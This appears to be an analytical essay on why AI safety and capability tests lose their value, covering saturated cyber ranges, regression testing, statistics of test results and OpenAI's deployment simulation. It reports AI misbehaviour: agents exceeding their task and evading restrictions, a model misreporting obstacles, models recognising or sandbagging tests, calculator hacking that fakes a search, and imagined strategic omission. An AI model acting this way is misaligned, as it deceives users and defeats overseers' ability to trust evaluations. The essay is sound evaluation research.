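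AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, has figures for each of these. The longest task takes 12 hours, and AISI put *h* at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, so *h* could double about 5.5 times before it reached the length of the longest task. At the doubling time of eight months that AISI estimated in November 2025, that would have taken almost four years. At its revised estimate of 4.7 months, from February 2026, it would have taken just over two. By May, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were solving nearly all the longest tasks. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time, and AISI calls its curve imperfect, but neither point explains an error that large.

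AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more. It also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, because models without the limit succeeded too often for AISI to calculate *h*. Even if the longest task took 120 hours instead of 12, the set would last only another 3.3 doublings, or about 16 months at the February rate. A human expert would need three working weeks to complete that task once for comparison.

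METR has run into the same shortage in software and research tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that those capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had to add more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in its original set.

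### Models that keep learning after release

Developers currently freeze a model before they test it, so users get the same model the testers did until the next update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers what would happen if a model kept learning from its users. In its example, a coding assistant refuses to write attack software and passes its tests. After release, some users push back and say they are security professionals, which is often true. The assistant learns that people who push back tend to be legitimate, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, even though no one has attacked it.

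The original score was accurate on the day of the test, and it becomes too favourable only if the model later changes for the worse. Testers could retest the model, but according to the essay, it might also learn from the tests, and so learn to pass them. Testing a copy would prevent the original from learning this way. Testers would still have to keep making and testing new copies, and if every customer's assistant learned separately, there would soon be too many to test.

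The essay concedes that learning of this kind hasn't reached leading models at scale. It also distinguishes this learning from memory features, which store notes about a user and leave the model unchanged. A developer can delete a bad note but doesn't know how to reliably remove something bad the model has learned. The distinction matters less to a tester, because notes can also change a model's behaviour, and a test that starts every item with an empty memory will miss those changes.

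### How quickly the cyber tests aged

The best-documented cases of tests going out of date are in cybersecurity. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated all its current cyber tests, and that it could no longer use them to track progress. The model solved close to 100% of the hacking challenges in Cybench. Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. This rule is generous, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would solve 96% of challenges. Counting single attempts might therefore have made the test somewhat better at distinguishing between models. On another test, CyberGym, Opus 4.6 scored 66% on single attempts, which is not saturation in the usual sense.

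AISI's most demanding tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports the first time a model completed one, a 32-step range called The Last Ones that AISI thought would take a human about 20 hours. AISI predicted that ranges without defences would soon stop separating the best models, and it began to build harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models solved the hardest of these in December.

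| Range | Reported | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
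| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three completions to six is weak evidence that the later version is better. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, there would be a gap of at least three between them more than a third of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is better evidence. AISI concluded that a developer can substantially change the estimate without releasing a new model.

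The Zero Energy result is harder to dismiss. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's statement that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and "was solved the first time we used it." Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no planted route for an attacker. Mathur's count of GPT-6 Astra's attempts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* leaves out a run that a technical fault cut short.

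The models did have an easier task than AISI intended, because a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). No human defenders were watching, either. AISI plans to correct the fault, and the same models might take longer to break into a repaired Zero Energy.

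Claims from outside these institutions are harder to check. In the Axios article *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the red-teaming company Armadin, said that Armadin's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. They did so with extra training and human expertise, and Armadin sells an alternative to such benchmarks.

Tests may be going out of date faster than before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR relied on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

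### Less time and higher costs

Testers could in principle keep up by writing new tests as fast as the old ones go out of date. In July 2026 several of them told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they were falling behind. Some had only days to study a model before its release, instead of the weeks they once had. Outside testers often shared a single connection to the model with a cap on its use, so they couldn't run large tests in the time they had. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed these limits to developers giving access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

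Harder tests also cost more. EquiStamp, a testing company, received a request for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, one that would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each would lose much of its value as a test item once someone published or fixed it.

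Dangerous tests need a secure environment. AISI suspended its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents it was testing went beyond their task and acted against real people. It announced on 1 October 2026, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, that it could resume most of its testing, with live monitoring and tighter control of internet access.

Models can't yet take over writing the tests. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. People therefore still have to write new tests, while models speed up at least some of the work of building the new models to be tested.

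### A change of kind

A saturated test at least shows that something is wrong, because every leading model gets nearly full marks. Lun Wang, who had recently left Google DeepMind, was worried about tests that keep producing ordinary scores after they have stopped measuring what matters. In his May 2026 essay *Your Evals Will Break and You Won't See It Coming*, he argues that most safety tests assume the next model will be a stronger version of the current one. If it is a different kind of thing, he writes, the whole system of evaluation "breaks silently" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Ex-Google DeepMind Researcher Warns Benchmarks Won't Save Us*).

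Wang imagines a model that learns to leave out facts to steer conversations towards outcomes that its training accidentally rewarded. Everything it tells the user is true, so it would get full marks on a test of factual accuracy, and a filter that examines each reply separately would find nothing to block. He wants tests that evolve along with the models, and he wants researchers to look for quantities that would signal a coming change. He also says that researchers are good at evaluating the models they already have.

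His example is closer to current testing than he suggests. OpenAI already tests for one kind of omission, in which agents leave obstacles out of their reports. But an agent that fails to mention an unreadable file is much easier to catch than one that chooses true facts to change a person's mind. To catch the second, a grader would need to know which facts were available and which of them mattered to the user.

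If tests break silently, as Wang predicts, ordinary-looking results are as consistent with a break as with no break. His argument is therefore more useful as a reason to look for early signals than as evidence that a break has happened.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Some of the fear that new models will differ in kind from older ones comes from reports that larger models suddenly acquire abilities that smaller ones lack. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo challenged those reports in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They found that over 92% of the claimed sudden abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exact match with the correct answer, and the other only when the model ranked the correct option first. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic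 answers, scores improved steadily with model size instead of jumping.

The Last Ones shows how this can happen. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model must complete all 32 steps and has the same chance *p* of completing each one. Its chance of finishing is then *p*³², which is less than 0.1% when *p* is 80%, about 3% at 90%, about 19% at 95%, and about 52% at 98%. Someone who counted only completed attacks would see almost no successes and then a sudden jump, although the model had been improving at each step all along.

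AISI also counted how many of the range's 32 steps models completed. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 before any model had finished the range, and Mythos Preview then averaged 22. Somebody watching this average, which is the sort of quantity Wang asks for, would have had some warning before April. Ten attempts are also too few to reveal a rare success.

This weakens the case that abilities testers already measure change suddenly. It is a weaker objection to Wang's example of strategic omission, which could develop as smoothly as arithmetic and still surprise everyone if nobody had been measuring it. Partial credit also matters less for an attack on a network, because the serious damage comes when the attack succeeds. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo claimed that many reported jumps came from the choice of measure, not that real jumps were impossible.

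### A beaten test as an alarm

Developers used to treat low scores on tests of dangerous capability as a reason to release a model. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described their reasoning that if a model can't do well on a biology quiz, it can hardly help build a biological weapon. That argument fails once models do well on the quiz. Chan, then at METR, expected developers to argue instead that a capable model couldn't cause harm while they watched it closely.

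A high score can therefore still give the developer a reason to put safeguards in place, even though it can't reassure anyone. After the Opus 4.6 results, Anthropic introduced faster detection of cyber misuse and said it might block malicious traffic in real time, although its policy set no formal threshold for cyber capability. It was also relying on internal testing and reports of real attacks, so the scores were only part of the reason.

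In response to the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days and to disconnect old systems they couldn't monitor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, admitted that none of the advice was new. He also said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

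A model can cross a test's threshold before it has the ability the test is meant to detect. Anthropic had set thresholds on AI research tasks, and if a model scored below them, Anthropic could rule out that it was able to do an entry-level researcher's work. Opus 4.6 crossed most of them. For instance, it made the training of a small language model 34 times faster, while the threshold was four times. Anthropic decided that the tests were no longer useful for ruling anything out, discontinued one set of them, and relied mainly on its staff's impressions.

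Anthropic surveyed 16 employees, and five at first thought that the model could already replace such a researcher, or probably could after three months of improvements to its tools. When Anthropic followed up with those five, they turned out to have had an easier or different threshold in mind, or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic mentions no similar check on the other eleven, and checking only the five could lower their number but not raise it. The concern still led Anthropic to prepare, as a precaution, the report on sabotage risks that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold, although Anthropic thought it had not.

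Once a test has raised concern about one model, it will probably do so for every later one, and the pass rate won't show whether safeguards that were enough for the first are enough for the next. Time and cost may show more. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed Zero Energy every time, but Help Net Security reports that the median run fell from 42.6 hours and $429 with the older model to 15.4 hours and $168 with the newer one. An attacker who can afford one attempt with the older model can therefore afford two with the newer one. In the same Axios interview, Slater wanted the next generation of tests to measure effort and cost, for a similar reason.

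None of this solves the problem of saturation in behaviour tests, where full marks mean good conduct. Every leading model passes a saturated test, including any model whose faults lie outside it, and the test will detect a problem only if a later version gets worse at something it already covers.

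## The case for fixed tests as an early check

OpenAI mainly uses its fixed tests to notice when a new version has got worse at something the tests already cover. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI treats all its measurements as proxies because exhaustive testing is impossible, and says it is still an open research question how well they carry over to unfamiliar situations. When OpenAI finds a failure in a model, it often writes a fixed set of tasks around that failure and reruns them on later models. Software engineers call this a regression test because it shows whether a fault they fixed has come back.

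The GPT-6.2 system cards cover several types of failure, including these:

| Failure type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Circumventing restrictions | An agent gets round an explicit denial or attacks infrastructure outside its task |
| Misleading users | The model hides or misdescribes an obstacle that kept it from finishing |
| Improper actions | An agent destroys something, exposes sensitive data or exceeds its permissions in a realistic workplace |
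| Unauthorised coordination | An agent carries out unauthorised requests from other agents |
| Violating behavioural requirements | The model departs from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published principles for its models |

Somebody had to name each of these failures before anyone could write a test for it. OpenAI relies on two other kinds of measurement to find failures nobody has named yet. First, it watches models during training and in real work. During reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, OpenAI tracks signs of misbehaviour from step to step and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause the run. Second, it gives the auditor agents a lot of computing power to search for failures too rare to turn up in ordinary work or too serious to wait for. The agents also check whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch those failures.

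Neither method compares models well, so OpenAI turns confirmed audit findings into fixed tests. This division of labour is sensible, although OpenAI does not report how many failures each kind of measurement finds.

### Comparing one version with the next

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model breaks a rule on 40 of 1,000 prompts and its successor does so on 70. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

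√(0.04 × 0.96/1,000 + 0.07 × 0.93/1,000) ≈ 0.0102,

or about one percentage point. The gap of three points is therefore about three standard errors. Two equally well-behaved models would differ by that much only about once in 300 comparisons, so the developer should look for a cause.

That formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, which loses some of the benefit of reusing the prompts. Suppose that both models failed on 25 of the prompts, only the old model failed on another 15, and only the new one failed on another 45. If the models were equally good, the 60 prompts that only one model failed on would split about evenly, and 15 to 45 is nearly four standard errors away from an even split. A developer that gave each model different prompts couldn't make this comparison.

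A developer that prefers fresh prompts can run the old model on them too, but each time the prompts change, it has to rerun every earlier model it wants to compare. With a fixed list, the old results stay usable, which makes a slow decline in safety easier to detect. If the violation rate rises from 4% to 5%, 6% and then 7% over four versions, each step is only about one standard error and looks like chance, but the first and last versions differ by about three standard errors.

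Saturation is much less of a problem when fixed tests serve as an early check. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide aimed mainly at teams building products, recommends that regression tests have a pass rate of nearly 100%, and that developers add hard tasks to the regression set once their agent has mastered them. Scores near 100% also vary less by chance, so a small drop is easier to detect. With 1,000 items, a fall from 99.8% to 98% is almost four standard errors, but a fall from 50% to 48.2% is less than one.

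A developer that runs many tests will see some false regressions. If it runs 50 on an unchanged model and investigates every difference of two standard errors or more, it should expect two or three false leads. With a threshold of three standard errors, it would get a false lead in only about one round of testing in eight.

Even when a model rarely fails a test, comparing its failure rate with an earlier model's can show that a behaviour is getting worse. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on coding tasks, the model went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5, though the absolute rate was still low.

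All this assumes that the test measures the same thing in both models. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads similar scores as a sign of losing ground. For example, a new model might break a rule on 80 prompts in ordinary use, but recognise half of them as tests and behave well on those. It would then record 40 violations, the same as an old model that breaks the rule on 40 prompts and recognises none as tests.

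### Cost, repetition and criteria set in advance

Fixed tests are cheap to rerun. Once someone has written the tasks and checked the grader, each run costs little more than computing time. At a cent per conversation, a developer could run 1,000 short items on 200 snapshots of a model in training for $2,000. Tests of agents cost more (the median bill for one run through Zero Energy is $168), but a developer can start with a few tasks. Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have effects large enough to show up in a small sample.

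Fixed tests cost little to run, so a developer can use them during training, while it can still change the model. Business Standard reports that companies are investing in tests they can use throughout development instead of relying on a final check. nostalgebraist's objection applies here, because a developer that uses a test to guide training can't treat passing it as independent evidence. The developer can avoid this problem by keeping a second set of tests out of training and running them only at the end.

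Other people can repeat a fixed test if they have the tasks and settings. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results. Developers can also store a model's answers and regrade them with a new grader to see how much of a change in score comes from the grader.

A fixed test also makes the developer choose a pass criterion before seeing the results. Suppose a faulty model has a 40% chance of passing under each of five reasonable criteria. If the developer picks one beforehand, the model passes 40% of the time. If the developer looks at the results first and picks a criterion the model met, it passes 92% of the time, assuming the criteria are independent. Real criteria overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a developer can choose this way without being dishonest.

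In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the next biology threshold, but he wanted to know what higher number would have crossed it. Stating a number doesn't bind a developer. When Opus 4.6 crossed most of Anthropic's thresholds for AI research, Anthropic decided that the tests were no longer useful. But because it had stated the numbers, outsiders could see that it was changing its approach.

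However, a criterion written in advance can be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the booking policy. Anthropic thought the loophole gave the user a better result, but another tester might have counted using it as misbehaviour. A fixed criterion shows which view the tester took, though it doesn't settle which view is right.

### Anthropic's advice on building better tests

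Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that good tests are hard to build, but it also defends testing, since it tells developers how to do it better. It says a safety test should measure whether a response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. The test should do this even for innocent requests that carry a high risk, such as a question about the right dose of a drug.

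Testers first need to choose what to measure. According to Ryan, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate biology and cybersecurity requests while withholding operational details that could enable harm, so a refusal rate is the wrong measure there too. Anthropic recommends that measurement specialists decide how to sample and score responses, and that subject experts identify realistic risks and decide what a good response looks like. Its guidance on wellbeing tests also asks testers to state exactly what counts as a pass, why it matters and where the evidence has gaps.

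Seemingly minor format choices, such as whether a question is multiple-choice, can change a result. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, asks readers to name the capital of Laos, then gives them the options Vientiane, London, Paris and Rome. Someone who can pick Vientiane from that list may not have been able to name it without the list.

Anthropic recommends testing models in long conversations because people extract harmful information by escalating gradually. A tester can script the user's messages or have another model play the user. A script gives every model the same messages, but the later ones may not fit what the model has just said. A simulated user can respond naturally, but then the test differs slightly between models.

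Anthropic also repeats its advice to check graders against human experts. In the earlier example, the old model had 40 violations and the new one had 70. If the grader misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 3% of good answers, it will report about 65 for the old model and 91 for the new one. Both figures are well above the true ones, but the gap of 26 is close to the true gap of 30. Grading errors therefore distort a comparison less than an absolute rate, provided the grader makes the same kinds of mistake on both models. The errors still add noise, and the difference shrinks from three standard errors to just over two.

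Anthropic asks developers to report statistical uncertainty and document their settings so that others can reproduce the result. Repeated trials also matter for agents, because one clean run is weak evidence. An agent that respects a restriction 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of respecting it every time in 100 independent trials.

Testing has risks because some tests run with the usual safeguards switched off. After incidents involving its models, Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access and added live monitoring to web-search tests that still needed a connection.

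### Why a failure is stronger evidence than a pass

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of new models have a serious defect, and that a test detects 60% of those defects and wrongly flags 5% of sound models.

Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the defect, and 60 of those fail the test. Of the 900 models without the defect, 45 also fail. So 60 of the 105 models that fail have the defect, which means a failure raises the chance of a defect from 10% to about 57%. Of the 895 models that pass, 40 have the defect, so a pass lowers the chance to about 4.5%.

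If the test ages so that it detects fewer defects, and the false alarms stay the same, the results change as follows:

| Share of defects detected | Chance of a defect after a pass | Chance of a defect after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

At a detection rate of 20%, a pass lowers the chance of a defect only from 10% to 8.6%, but a failure still triples the initial 10%. The test becomes useless for this purpose only when a defective model is no more likely to fail than a sound one, as in the last row. Much of the disagreement between critics and defenders arises because critics look at the middle column and defenders look at the last one.

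If a safety test caught 95% of serious defects and had a 5% false alarm rate, a pass would shift the odds that a model has a serious defect as much as a failure would. Defenders of safety tests seldom claim a detection rate close to that.

Even with the fresh test, 45 of the 105 failures are false alarms. A failure is therefore a reason to investigate. OpenAI did this when GPT-5.2 Instant's score fell, and part of the fall turned out to come from grading errors.

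### What capability tests can establish

Capability tests set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart explain that testers have no principled way to know whether they have seen the model's best performance.

On a test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write past the memory set aside for it. When researchers on Project Naptime gave the same model better tools and a better way of organising its work, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The first result was accurate for that setup but greatly understated what the model could do.

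How much this matters depends on who might use an ability that the tests missed. To guard against human misuse, testers need to find only the abilities that an attacker could draw out of the model. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could do this in principle, especially if testers can retrain the model and attackers can't. They doubt that current tests achieve this, and someone who stole the model could retrain it much as the testers can. If the danger is that the model itself acts against people's wishes, testers need to do more than outdo human attackers, because the model might use abilities that no tester had drawn out.

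The lower bound also applies only to the task tested. Batalis points out that a model that can find errors planted in published laboratory protocols may still be unable to help someone work out why an experiment failed.

Developers also hope these tests will give early warning about future models. They assume that a milder ability will appear first, leaving time to prepare safeguards before the dangerous one arrives. Barnett and Thiergart call this assumption poorly supported. The gap could be shorter than the time between tests, or a single improvement could produce both abilities at once. They accept that a high score can show the latest point at which a developer must act. Defenders of fixed tests can use this in their argument, but the test is then an early check only if the developer acts on the first worrying score.

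### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain said it also fell short in how it reported its work to users. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one for each problem.

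Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe. It had also become less likely to slack off on hard tasks. OpenAI therefore had to weigh persistence against restraint, and a test of persistence alone would have shown an improvement.

The two evaluations were probably fixed tests, though the public accounts don't establish this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in early September, has named tests in both areas, such as "Respecting Warnings" and "Broken Search Tool". Both names also appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card from 7 October, which suggests that OpenAI reuses a standing set of tests. However, the September card also reports a deployment simulation based on OpenAI's own coding work, which could also have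 shown a decline between versions.

The October card has a section called "Blocker Deception", a heading that the September card lacks. OpenAI may have added a test for hidden obstacles after its experience with GPT-6.1 Astra, or it may have renamed an older one called "Coding Deception". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has the same "Blocker Deception" heading.

Other things could also have influenced the decision. Days earlier, OpenAI had paused much of its work with its most capable models after an agent in training got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot. That agent was a different model, but the incident may have made OpenAI less willing to take a risk with GPT-6.1 Astra. The test results at least gave OpenAI specific reasons to hold back this model.

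About seven weeks later, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which it released even though their reporting of obstacles had also declined. This doesn't prove that OpenAI had lowered its standard. GPT-6.1 Astra's reporting may have been much worse, and that model also had the problem with authorisation, whereas the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The tests gave OpenAI grounds for its decision, but it still had to use its judgement.

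### False assurance

The most serious objection to this defence is that people will relax after a pass. Suppose again that 10% of models have a serious defect, and that without a test the developer would release each model slowly, under close monitoring, which would prevent half of the resulting disasters and leave a 5% chance of disaster. Now suppose that the developer runs the test, withholds any model that fails, and drops the slow release for any that passes.

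| Share of defects detected | Chance of disaster if the developer drops the slow release | Chance of disaster if it keeps the slow release |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | 5% |
| 60% | 4% | 2% |
| 20% | 8% | 4% |

Running the fresh test and dropping the slow release is slightly safer than keeping the slow release and not testing, but doing the same with the aged test is more dangerous. In general, replacing a precaution with a test increases the danger whenever the test catches a smaller share of defects than the precaution would have.

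Developers have given reasons to fear that their tests catch less than they appear to. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if GPT-6 Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Neither statement shows that a model has fooled a developer this way, but both make a passing result harder to trust.

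Readers can also trust published results more than the results justify. The essay *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that developers usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, even when a model has scored highly on tests of biology or hacking. The danger is greater if a regulator treats a pass as sufficient, because the regulator sees less of the other evidence.

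Defenders answer that the mistake is dropping the other precautions. OpenAI says it combines fixed tests with other evidence. It also says that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. Similarly, Batalis says that a laboratory experiment can be well designed and still not support a broader claim.

The table supports this answer, because the test reduces the danger in every case where the developer keeps its slow release. But the answer depends on developers keeping the slow release even when they are in a hurry, and a good test can't guarantee that they will. Developers also need a rough estimate of how much their tests still catch. They could train models with known faults and count how many the tests detect, although this would measure detection only for the kinds of fault they had thought to plant.

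## The case for tests drawn from real use or generated afresh

Nobody could list every situation a model will meet, but testers can still evaluate it in situations they didn't anticipate. The developer can test the next model on the millions of messages users have already written to the current one. Testers can also extrapolate from near misses to failures too rare to show up in a sample, or have one model write test cases for another.

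### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They sample real ChatGPT conversations at random, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages. The model awaiting release then writes the next reply. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and the researchers add any that matter to their list of categories. For each category, they finalize the grader's instructions and use the rate of misbehaviour the grader reports as their forecast. After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model to see how close the forecast was.

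Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 for the next train to Leeds. The researchers discard its reply and have GPT-5.4 write a new one. If GPT-5.4 claims to have checked a timetable it never opened, the grader counts a case of lying about tools. If there are 200 such cases in 100,000 replayed conversations, the forecast for GPT-5.4 is 200 per 100,000 replies. The researchers didn't have to think of asking about trains, and the topic comes up in the sample about as often as in real use. Replayed conversations are also harder for models to distinguish from real use than other tests are.

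The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories, of which eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate, self-harm and emotional dependence, and most of the rest concern deception. They excluded business customers, programming agents, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't agreed to share their data from the forecasts. The results therefore describe ordinary chat much better than they describe agents at work.

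### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI had a fixed set of difficult prompts drawn from earlier models' failures. Williams and colleagues used both this set and the simulation to predict whether nine kinds of harmful content would become more or less common with each of three releases. In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did in 7. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

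Three of the difficult prompts' six misses involve extremist content. Every model got full marks on the extremism prompts, so those prompts predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. This is a fair way to score a saturated test, but it leaves only two cases in which the prompts predicted the wrong direction and the simulation predicted the right one. The simulation was right in all five cases where the methods differed. If neither method were better, one of them would be right in all five about once in 16 tries, so the simulation's advantage is likely but not firmly established. The researchers also made their predictions for two of the three releases retrospectively.

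The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were a stricter test. Williams and colleagues registered them on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and revised the forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
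| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. It also predicted that fabricated facts and calculator hacking would become much less common, but both became more common.

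Across all 20 categories, the simulation did not beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. It scored better in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The *p*-value was 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two times in three. The simulation scored better than rates estimated from the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat that result as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

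They point out that the simulation did better on large changes. It was closer than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But this comparison favors the simulation, because the researchers selected those categories for having changed, so the no-change assumption is off by at least that factor in every one. A developer can't know before a release which categories will change.

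A developer can see where the forecast differs from the current rate. In the published figures, eight of the 20 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of those eight rates then moved in the predicted direction. The other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking) rose, although the forecasts implied they would fall.

The predictions of direction probably did better because the researchers compared two simulated rates, one for the old model and one for the new. A distortion that affects both simulations equally cancels out in the comparison. This is a reason to trust the simulation more for comparing models than for estimating an absolute rate.

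OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases, so a true rate of 10 would typically come with a forecast of about 15 or 7. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is not very impressive, because some kinds of misbehaviour are consistently dozens of times more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of just under 0.9 for the simulation and almost the same for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

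To find out where the errors came from, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The simulation didn't reproduce the real rates, as a perfect one would have, and this mismatch explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked mattered less, which is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict users. But the four models were closely related and used in the same product, so users had little reason to change what they asked.

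In a typical category, the real rates also varied more from week to week under one model than they changed between that model and the next. OpenAI changed the models' instructions during those weeks, so the models may not explain the variation. Williams and colleagues now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

### Calculator hacking

The largest error for GPT-5.4, a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. A user who asked for a percentage could think the model had looked something up.

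Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that a simulation can reveal a failure nobody has listed. When Williams and colleagues replayed earlier conversations with GPT-5.1 and ran their auditor on the replies, they found that the audit would have revealed the behaviour before the release. However, they already knew about it when they ran this test, and it was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study. They accept that one fairly prevalent failure is limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

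The simulation could find a failure without accurately forecasting its rate. A developer who relied on it in March would have thought that calculator hacking had nearly disappeared, when it was about to triple.

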